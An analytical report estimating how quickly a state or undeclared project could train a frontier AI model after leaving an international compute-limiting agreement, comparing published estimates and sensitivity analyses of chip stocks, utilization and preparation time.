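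The full model gives 12 months, because the follower's research speeds up as its AI improves and its computing capacity grows.

Gan assumes that this capacity doubles every six months, even during the pause, so after two years it is 16 times as large. In the model, quadrupling research computation doubles the speed of research, so 16 times the capacity would make the follower's own research four times as fast but would not speed up copying. The simple formula then gives 7.0 months, and the full model gives 5.74. If computing capacity did not grow, Gan's full equation would give about 15 months no matter when the follower restarted.

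A shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if computing capacity doubles every three months instead of every six.

The initial 12 months is an illustrative input, not a finding. Gan took it from another group's worked example and fitted the model to it. The result also depends heavily on how similar the two countries are. At the start of the pause, a follower that had as much computing capacity as the leader and copied nothing would still be six months behind, but it would catch up in 4.4 months.

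It is also unclear how much overtaking a paused rival would matter. In Gan's calibration, a follower that restarts at the beginning of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader. But the leader still reaches the top of the index first, in month 39.6, even if it waits until the pause ends to restart. The shrinking catch-up time therefore matters most if even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower could use it before the leader restarted.

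### How a growing chip stock shortens breakout

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets the governing council limit how many AI chips the parties produce each year, so chip stocks need not grow as Gan assumes. The parties could replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile. The table shows how this could affect the illustrative state's breakout time if it leaves the agreement at the start, after one year or after two. The target is still 5×10^27 FLOP, and the totals include the usual 150 days of preparation and finishing work.

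| Change in the chip stock each year | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth (Gan's assumption) | 439 days | 222 days | 168 days |
| 2.6-fold growth (the rate used earlier for 2026) | 439 days | 261 days | 193 days |
| Replacement only | 439 days | 439 days | 439 days |
| No production, and 5% of chips fail | 439 days | 455 days | 471 days |

In the first row, the training run shrinks from 289 days to 18 over the two years, so further growth could save at most another 18 days. The actual saving would be smaller, because 18 days is already less than the 24 to 45 days estimated earlier as the shortest efficient run for this target.

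The formula makes run time inversely proportional to the number of chips, whereas Gan's model has diminishing returns to research computation. This difference is reasonable because doubling the chips can halve the time needed for a fixed amount of arithmetic, but probably would not halve the time needed to discover a better training method.

### A notice period, a target and a rule of thumb

Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest build to date and assumes an outsider that already has its chips and is just starting to build a site for them. Finke also cites a planned gigawatt-scale site that would take 12 months, but the shorter period lets the signatories act before even a very fast builder finishes.

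In the breakout formula, these four months cover only cluster preparation. If the outsider had 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilization and the permitted limit was 10^26 FLOP, training would take another 29 days. With 30 days of finishing work, the outsider would have its model after about six months.

The weakest premise is that a signatory gives notice of withdrawal on the day the outsider starts building. If it discovered the construction two months late, it would still be bound by the agreement for two months after the site was ready, and the outsider could have finished its model by then.

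A notice period might also do little to delay a signatory that wanted to leave. If the illustrative state gave four months' notice and spent that time preparing its cluster, it could lawfully start training on about day 120, the same day it would start after an open breach. The notice period would delay training only if the agreement also banned preparation, or if the state could have been ready sooner. But it would guarantee that other governments knew on the first day that the state was leaving.

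A September 2026 proposal, modelled on the Iran deal, sets a target breakout time and derives the limits needed to achieve it. The limits would keep every party at least two to three years from AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The author considers one year enough for governments to respond, but wants a margin in case the estimate is wrong. If the actual time were a third of the planned time, for example, a three-year plan would still leave one year, but a one-year plan would leave only four months.

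The proposal suggests a tradeoff between chips and capability, in which permitting a weaker model and twice as many chips might give the same breakout time as permitting a stronger model. If someone leaked a better training method, the authority in charge could order the parties to delete their best models or reduce their chips.

Restating the target in the common formula requires a number of FLOP. Suppose the dangerous model took 5×10^27 FLOP to train. A two-year breakout leaves 580 days for training after the usual 150 days of preparation and finishing work, so the run would need about 249,000 H100-equivalents. The illustrative state can free only half of its chips, so it could own at most about 499,000. A three-year breakout leaves 945 days for training, which lowers the number in the run to about 153,000 and the limit on the whole stock to about 306,000. If the model turned out to need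 only a third as much computation, breakout would take 343 days with the higher limit and 465 with the lower, so only the three-year target would still leave governments a full year.

The conversion leaves out the author's greatest worry, that AI speeds up AI research and so the last stretch of progress toward dangerous AI may be the fastest. Nobody can reliably measure how far away dangerous AI is, so the two-to-three-year target is hard to turn into a chip limit.

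The last estimate comes from a 2025 forum discussion about export controls. A contributor estimated that a developer needs 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. The contributor summarised this as one to two years, although the ranges add up to 12 to 30 months.

The first range includes time to buy the chips, which a state using its existing stock would not need. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year and building a data centre takes one to two years. The contributor's 6 to 12 months therefore seems to apply to a buyer that already has somewhere to put the chips. The second range is consistent with the illustrative case, in which training and finishing work take 319 days, or ten and a half months. But it is a rule of thumb that does not specify the size of the run, so it cannot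 show whether the illustrative figure is right.

### The undeclared project in *Plan A*

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is what the group recommends, which it says is not its best guess about what will happen. *Plan A* also had to address how much progress a project outside the deal could make in secret.

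In the version of the scenario that includes such a project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research and development. The project therefore has about 0.25% of the world total, or about 0.5% of the part used for AI research and development.

The group's general estimate is wider. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, which the group posted the day after the scenario, quotes an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of world capacity, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 200 million. The estimate is for a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal and leaves the United States without unambiguous evidence. The reader gives a median of 1.5 million, which, according to the reply, does not yet account for detection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan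 A* reports that the group expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5%, or about 3 million, untraced.

The project in the scenario happens to have as many chips as the illustrative state uses for its training run. If it used all of them at 40% utilization, it could do 5×10^27 FLOP in 289 days. Across the published interval, the run would take 52 to 723 days.

The paper nevertheless predicts slow progress for the project, because the project's goal is superintelligence and the declared projects have about 200 times as much computing capacity for research. The frontier would also have advanced by 2029. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra, they would reach 2.5×10^28 FLOP in autumn 2028. A single run of that size would take the project almost four years.

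The weakest premise is that a project with few chips would also lack good methods. One reader asked what would stop such a project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. Plan A aims for capabilities to grow mainly through more chips because methods could leak to such a project, while chips would not. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that its team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain.

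### What happens if the deal breaks down later

Under *Plan A*, the parties limit progress in software but keep adding chips. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation otherwise sympathetic to the plan, argues that this would make a later breakdown much more dangerous. The danger it considers is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

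In the scenario, the world's computing capacity grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Forethought combines the two:

By 2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast

By 2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast, or roughly 600

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These times depend heavily on how much extra computation is assumed to speed up research. In Gan's model, 100 times as much computation makes research only ten times as fast, so the same explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

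The run-time formula cannot produce such a large change. If the illustrative state had a hundred times as many chips, the formula would cut its run from 289 days to 3, but breakout would still take 153 days because of the preparation and finishing work. Forethought's times are much shorter because AI systems would do the research and the software would be almost ready. Under the plan, companies publish their new algorithms, including any that the parties then ban as too dangerous, so a party that left could immediately start using all the banned ones.

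*Plan A* relies on a threat to prevent this. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them, and each side's chips would need regular permission from the other to keep running. Forethought doubts that governments would detect a violation and act within days, or that they would choose to destroy most of the physical economy, since factories and robots would have to be destroyed along with the data centres. It suggests pausing the growth in chips first and letting software improve slowly. The parties could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it much harder to get rid of chips that had become valuable.

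*Additional research for Plan A* concedes that a version of the plan that mainly limited chips would address this objection and be easier to enforce. The plan adds chips anyway to shrink the undeclared project's share of the world's total. If that project stayed at 500,000 H100-equivalents while the total grew 100-fold, its share would fall from 0.25% to 0.0025%. Forethought replies that better security could reduce leaks and the parties could favour methods that work only with very large numbers of chips.

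The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a secret or an open breakout is the greater danger. Adding chips leaves a small secret project further behind, but it also lets any large party that keeps its share of them break out openly in less time. Forethought's argument seems stronger for the case examined here, a state with a large declared stock. An agreement meant to keep such a state's breakout time long would have to limit the growth of its chip stock.

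### The estimates in common terms

The last column of the table assumes 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed. If an estimate has no target in FLOP, the column uses 5×10^27 FLOP where a conversion makes sense.

| Estimate | Start | End | Chips | Target | Published result | In the common formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, small group | Training begins | Ceiling reached | 16 H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | Run time of 5 years |
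| A reader's reply to them | Training begins | Frontier run matched | 16 H100s | 5×10^26 FLOP | 1,981 years | Run time of 2,476 years |
| Scher and colleagues, industry dismantled | Country starts rebuilding | AI infrastructure exists | None at first | Not in FLOP | A decade or more | Not possible: no chips to count |
| Gan | Follower restarts in secret | Paused leader matched | Not given | Leader's capability | 12 months, falling to 5.74 after two years | Not possible: no chips or FLOP |
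| Finke | Outsider starts building | Site ready | Enough for the largest permitted run | Permitted limit | 4 months | Cluster preparation only; about 6 months in all for 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s |
| September 2026 proposal | Permitted AI | Dangerous AI | Set to fit the target time | A capability | At least 2–3 years | A total stock of at most 499,000 (two years) or 306,000 (three years) H100-equivalents, with half of it in the run |
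| Forum estimate | Chips ordered | Model developed | Not given | Not given | 12–30 months | Partly: 6–12 months of preparation, then 6–18 of training and finishing |
| AI Futures Project, undeclared project | Deal begins | Superintelligence | 500,000 H100-equivalents | A capability | Slow progress | Run time of 289 days for 5×10^27 FLOP, but not for superintelligence |
| Forethought | Deal breaks down in 2033 or 2040 | Superintelligence | About 100 or 10,000 times the 2030 stock | A capability | Two weeks, or less than a day | Not possible: AI research speed, not FLOP, sets the time |

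## How much the answer changes when the assumptions change

In the complete illustrative case, the state finishes its model 469 days after deciding to break out. Engineers take 120 days to prepare the cluster, while other staff spend 90 of those days on the pipeline. Training takes 289 days and finishing work takes 60:

120 + 289 + 60 = 469 days

Earlier totals allowed only 30 days for finishing work after pretraining. Sixty seems safer, because xAI released Grok 3 about six weeks after pretraining ended, and OpenAI released GPT-4 after about seven months. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam took four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s, compared with 22 days for pretraining, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Part of each of these periods is chip time that the formula already counts in the run, so the 60 days are still a judgement.

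### What more chips can and cannot do

If the state doubles its available chips to a million, the training run takes 145 days instead of 289. Breakout time falls by only 31%, from 469 days to 325, because the other 180 days stay the same.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let s be the run's share of breakout time, and suppose the state multiplies its available chips by k:

cut in breakout time = s × (1 − 1/k)

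The share of breakout time that depends on the number of chips, s, is 289 of 469 days, or 62%. Doubling the chips (k = 2) therefore cuts breakout time by 62% × ½, or 31%. Adding 10% more chips saves 26 days, or 5.6%, and even unlimited chips could cut the time by only 62%. Halving the chips (k = ½) lengthens breakout by 62%, to 759 days.

The result of the catch-up model in Gan also changes little when the assumptions change. Cutting the follower's own research speed by 10% adds about 0.6 months, or 5%, to a 12-month catch-up time.

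The rule slightly overstates the benefit of extra chips, because doubling the chips does not quite double the speed. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a two-trillion-parameter model on 6,144 and then 12,288 Nvidia GB300s with the same batch size. The larger cluster was 1.84 times as fast. At that ratio, doubling the illustrative state's chips would cut breakout by 28% instead of 31%.

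It also assumes that preparation takes equally long for any number of chips. In one of its projections, Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds a year of lead time. If the same held for the illustrative state, doubling its chips would add 110 days of preparation and shorten breakout by only 35 days overall. Adding chips beyond about 913,000 would lengthen breakout. Epoch AI's assumption is too pessimistic for chips already running, since the projection is about companies that have to buy chips and build sites for them. A state could also leave the surplus chips out of the run.

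### The 800,000-chip point

With about 800,000 available chips, the run takes 180 days, the same as the fixed steps. The illustrative state can free only half its chips, so it would need to own about 1.6 million. Losing chips adds much more time below that level than above it.

| Available chips | Chip stock | Run time | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200,000 | 6,400,000 | 45 days | 225 days |
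| 1,600,000 | 3,200,000 | 90 days | 270 days |
| 800,000 | 1,600,000 | 181 days | 361 days |
| 400,000 | 800,000 | 362 days | 542 days |
| 200,000 | 400,000 | 723 days | 903 days |

Halving the stock adds 45 days to breakout in the first row and 362 days in the fourth. A limit on chip numbers therefore adds little time until it brings a state's stock near or below this point. Above that point, negotiators could gain more time by lengthening the fixed steps, for example by keeping chips away from large training networks or stopping laboratories from practising on big models.

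The same percentage cut in chips can delay one country much more than another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If 72% of them were in the United States, half of the American stock could finish the illustrative run in about 20 days, and halving that stock would add another 20 days. China had roughly 1.75 million H100-equivalents. Half of that stock, which is close to the 800,000-chip point, would take 165 days to finish the run, and halving the stock would add another 165 days.

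The point depends on how much compute the model needs and how long the fixed steps take. For a model that needs 10^27 FLOP, it is about 160,000 available chips. If a state could start training on day 90 instead of day 120, the point for the original model would rise to about 965,000 chips.

### One input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and leaves the others at their illustrative values. The ranges come from the earlier sections, except for the upper end of the first range, which comes from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post with a forecast of about 2×10^28 FLOP for the largest models of 2028. The rows are ordered by the gap between the shortest and longest breakout.

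| Input | Range | Breakout time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^27 to 2×10^28 FLOP | 238–1,337 days | 1,099 days |
| Cluster preparation | already running, to built from bare ground | 439–1,071 days | 632 days |
| Available share | 80% to 20% | 361–903 days | 542 days |
| Pipeline preparation | 30 to 540 days | 469–889 days | 420 days |
| Utilization | 50% to 20% | 411–759 days | 348 days |
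| Chip stock | 1.5 million to 667,000 | 373–614 days | 241 days |
| Network | one campus, to ten sites using DiLoCo | 469–698 days | 229 days |
| Finishing work | 30 to 210 days | 439–619 days | 180 days |

The ranking of the assumptions depends on how wide a range each one is given. In the run-time formula, the four main inputs have equal effects when they are wrong by the same factor. Doubling the target adds 289 days, as does halving the chip stock, the available share or the utilization. Doubling the cluster preparation time adds only 120 days, and doubling the pipeline preparation time adds 60.

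Training compute comes first partly because it depends on which model is chosen as the target. If an agreement defines the forbidden model as one trained with 5×10^27 FLOP, training compute is known and this row is unnecessary. The row is still needed if the target is a rival's model whose training compute is secret. For example, Epoch AI estimates 3.4×10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range of about a factor of three in each direction.

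Even an available share of 20% may be too high for a state that has to bargain with chip owners. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that companies could gather only 10% to 40% of existing supply for a distributed run. At 10%, the illustrative run would take 1,447 days. But a government can requisition chips, which is a reason to expect a larger share in a real breakout.

Recent results support both ends of the utilization range. Using 8-bit arithmetic, Fan and colleagues' larger cluster reached 1,060 trillion FLOP per second on each GB300, or 47% of the chip's 16-bit rating, not counting stoppages. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model trained on 4,096 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. The run's recorded chip-hours imply a utilization of about 31%, but the project's estimate of 90 days with overheads implies about 21%. The range starts above Beam's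 14% because engineers have time to fix early faults during a long run. At Beam's best steady speed and its goodput after the fixes, utilization would have been 19%.

Errors in the chip count have the sixth-largest effect on the estimated training time, although inspectors would probably spend the most effort on that count. The number of chips still matters, and parties can change it by agreement, which they cannot easily do with utilization.

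### Combining the uncertainties

Suppose each of the four inputs to run time could be wrong by a factor of two: training compute, chip stock, available share and utilization. If all four errors pushed the same way, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 16. Independent errors usually cancel in part. To combine them, count each factor of two as one doubling, square the doublings, add them, and take the square root:

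√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 doublings, or a factor of four

289 ÷ 4 = 72 days

289 × 4 = 1,157 days

If "a factor of two" means one standard deviation, each input has about a two-in-three chance of lying between half and twice its estimate. The run then has about a two-in-three chance of taking between 72 and 1,157 days, with roughly a one-in-six chance of being shorter and the same chance of being longer. Adding 180 days for the fixed steps gives a breakout time of 252 to 1,337 days, without allowing for errors in those 180 days.

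The average of such a range is a poor guide for planning because very long runs pull it up. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 756 days and the median is 289.

The long end of the range is probably too long, because a state facing a 1,157-day run could finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before it starts. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed threefold a year, with a confidence interval of twofold to sixfold. At threefold, the state could wait 415 days and then train for 332, finishing in 747 days. Across the confidence interval, the shortest total ranges from 558 to 941 days. But waiting helps only if the state can obtain the new methods and its target is a fixed level of ability.

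No such option shortens the low end, but correlated errors could widen the range in both directions. A state with an unreliable power supply, for example, might have fewer chips available and also lose more training time on those it has. Reflection had several power failures that made its whole fleet unusable. If each pair of the four errors had a correlation of 0.3, so that they tended to lengthen or shorten the run together, the factor of four would become 6.8 and the range would widen to between 43 and 1,956 days.

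Errors can also offset each other. An analyst who wrongly excludes old and scattered chips will underestimate the available share, but including those chips would lower the average utilization. If two of the four errors cancelled exactly, the range would narrow to 109 to 771 days.

The range narrows further, to between 143 and 584 days, if an agreement fixes the target in FLOP and inspectors and engineers can reduce the other three errors to a factor of 1.5 each. Run time is then uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

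### Three states with different critical paths

These states all want a model trained with 5×10^27 FLOP, but different steps determine how soon they get it.

| | Large running fleet | Stored fleet without power | Scattered fleet of mixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | 6,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chips in the run | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Cluster preparation | 56 days | 896 days | 120 days |
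| Pipeline preparation | 30 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| Run time | 48 days | 145 days | 338 days |
| Finishing work | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Breakout time | 164 days | 1,101 days | 668 days |
| Saved by doubling the chips | 24 days | 72 days | 169 days |

The first state has about as many chips as the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for those developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The state's laboratories have been training models up to the permitted limit, so their pipeline is almost ready. The total time therefore depends on the eight weeks allowed for redirecting the clusters, then the training run and the finishing work. The finishing work takes the longest, so the state would save more time by halving it than by doubling its chips.

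For the same reason, an analyst does not need an exact chip count. Breakout takes 148 days if the state has 1.5 times as many chips as estimated, and 188 days if it has two-thirds as many. A bigger doubt is whether three million chips can work efficiently on one run. If each doubling from 500,000 chips multiplied the speed by only 1.84, as in Fan and colleagues' test, the run would take 60 days instead of 48. The larger cluster in that test had only about 31,000 H100-equivalents, so this is a long extrapolation.

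In the second state, every chip is in a crate, so none serves users and all can join the run. The buildings are ready, but the state has to order transformers and wait the American average of 128 weeks. The total time depends on how long it takes to get power, then do the run and finishing work. Installing the chips takes much less time than getting power. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to bring delivered hardware into use in May 2025, and weeks by the end of that year.

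Doubling this state's stockpile would cut breakout time by only 7%, even if the extra chips needed no more preparation. Getting power sooner would save far more time. If the state already had suitable turbines and installed them at xAI's pace, it could power a million H100s in 182 to 238 days, and breakout would take 387 to 443 days. The pipeline would take 180 days, almost as long as the power supply, so speeding up power alone any further would save little time.

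The third state has 500,000 available H100-equivalents at ten sites. Half are Nvidia chips, and half are from another maker. The state's engineers have never written training code for the other maker's chips, so they need six extra months to adapt the software. The sites exchange compressed updates with DiLoCo, which brings the run to 301 days if there is no loss of quality.

Mixing chips slows the run further, although tests disagree on how much:

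- In *HARP* (2025), a mixed cluster with 93% of a uniform cluster's rated speed achieved 82.7% of its throughput, an extra loss of about 11%.
- Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, reached up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system.
- *HetCCL* (2026) reports that one mixed pair of servers took only 7.6% longer per step than two Nvidia servers. But going from four mixed servers to eight raised throughput by at most 51%, when perfect scaling would have doubled it.

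The last two tests used models with only seven or eight billion parameters. The table uses the 11% loss, which makes the run 338 days long. If ten copies of the model also needed 1.7 times as much computation as one, breakout would take about 910 days.

Software delays the third state's training, because the cluster is ready 150 days before the code for the second kind of chip. The state could finish sooner by starting training at the Nvidia sites on day 120 and adding the others on day 270. In those 150 days, the Nvidia sites, which have half of the chips, would do about 75 days' worth of the whole fleet's work, so breakout would fall to about 593 days. This depends on new sites being able to join partway through training, which Google has tested only at a much smaller scale.

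Fleets like this may be common. In July 2026, the roughly 60 sites Epoch AI tracked had about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By September, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with 44%, so some of the remaining chips are probably in large sites it has not yet found.

### Which shortcuts make an estimate too short or too long

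The table shows what some common shortcuts do to the calculation. The last column removes the shortcut and leaves everything else the same.

| Shortcut | Direction | Result | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the whole fleet into the run | Too short | 325 days | 469 days |
| Using the chips' rated speed | Too short | 296 days | 469 days |
| Leaving out preparation and finishing work | Too short | 289 days | 469 days |
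| All three together | Too short | 58 days | 469 days |
| Assuming the algorithms of the first day | Too long | 469 days | 382 days |
| Using a commercial build from bare ground for a state with prepared halls | Too long | 1,071 days | 469 days |
| Taking the largest known run as the target when a smaller one would do | Too long | 238 days | 186 days |

An analyst who relies on chip sales can overcount the chips available for training in two ways. The first is to count chips that aren't running. Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The second is to assume that none of the chips are being used for other work.

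Using MFU as the utilization is a milder form of the rated-speed error, because MFU leaves out stoppages. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) does this when it converts FLOP to chip-hours with the MFU that Meta reported for Llama 3.1.

The estimate assumes the state trains with the algorithms available on the first day. It is too long if the state can use improvements that appear while it prepares its cluster. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the computation needed falls by 30% in 120 days, and the run takes 202 days instead of 289. Across Epoch AI's range for the rate of progress, breakout would take between 341 and 410 days.

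The largest known training run can be a poor target because developers need very different amounts of computation to train models of similar ability. The last row compares GPT-6 Astra's roughly 10^27 FLOP with the 10^26 that was enough for some of Anthropic's frontier models. Older models are even cheaper to match. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that repeating a 2023 training run that cost tens of millions of dollars would cost less than ten million in 2026, and argues that a determined state can always build last year's model. But if the state wants to match a frontier that is still moving, the largest past run could be too small a target.

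The illustrative case holds the chip stock fixed, which also makes the estimate too long for any state that still receives chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the state's available chips grew at that rate and new chips joined the run immediately, breakout would take 331 days instead of 469.

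Shortcuts that push the estimate in opposite directions can cancel out, so neither is noticed. An analyst who puts the whole fleet into the run and also doubles the target to 10^28 FLOP still gets 289 days. The total looks right, but anyone who uses the estimate to work out what happens if the state frees more chips will get the wrong answer.

### When to plan for the short end

A government deciding how often to inspect, or how quickly it must be able to respond, should plan for the short end of the range (250 days) rather than the median (469 days) if responding too late would be worse than overspending on monitoring. If it plans for 469 days and the state finishes in 250, it may have no time left to act.

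If the planner can put rough costs on the two mistakes, a standard result from decision theory gives the point in the range to choose:

percentile = cost per day of planning too short ÷ (cost per day of planning too short + cost per day of planning too long)

If each day of overestimating the breakout time does nine times as much harm as each day of underestimating it, the planner should use the 10th percentile. With run time uncertain by a factor of four, this gives a breakout time of 229 days, including 49 days of training. If the two errors are equally harmful, the planner should use the median breakout time of 469 days. A cautious planner should also assume less time for the fixed steps if the state's clusters might be ready in under 120 days.

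The median is better for comparing two draft agreements or deciding which input to study next. If negotiators used the short end for one proposal and the median for another, the difference between the estimates could come from the choice of percentile instead of the terms. A state can also use the median to estimate when its own programme will probably finish, but a state that must not be late should use the long end.

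Narrowing the range of estimates helps a cautious planner even when the median stays the same. If better inspections and a fixed target reduced the uncertainty in run time from a factor of four to a factor of two, the 10th percentile would rise from 229 days to 298, and the government could count on 69 more days even if no one gave up any chips.
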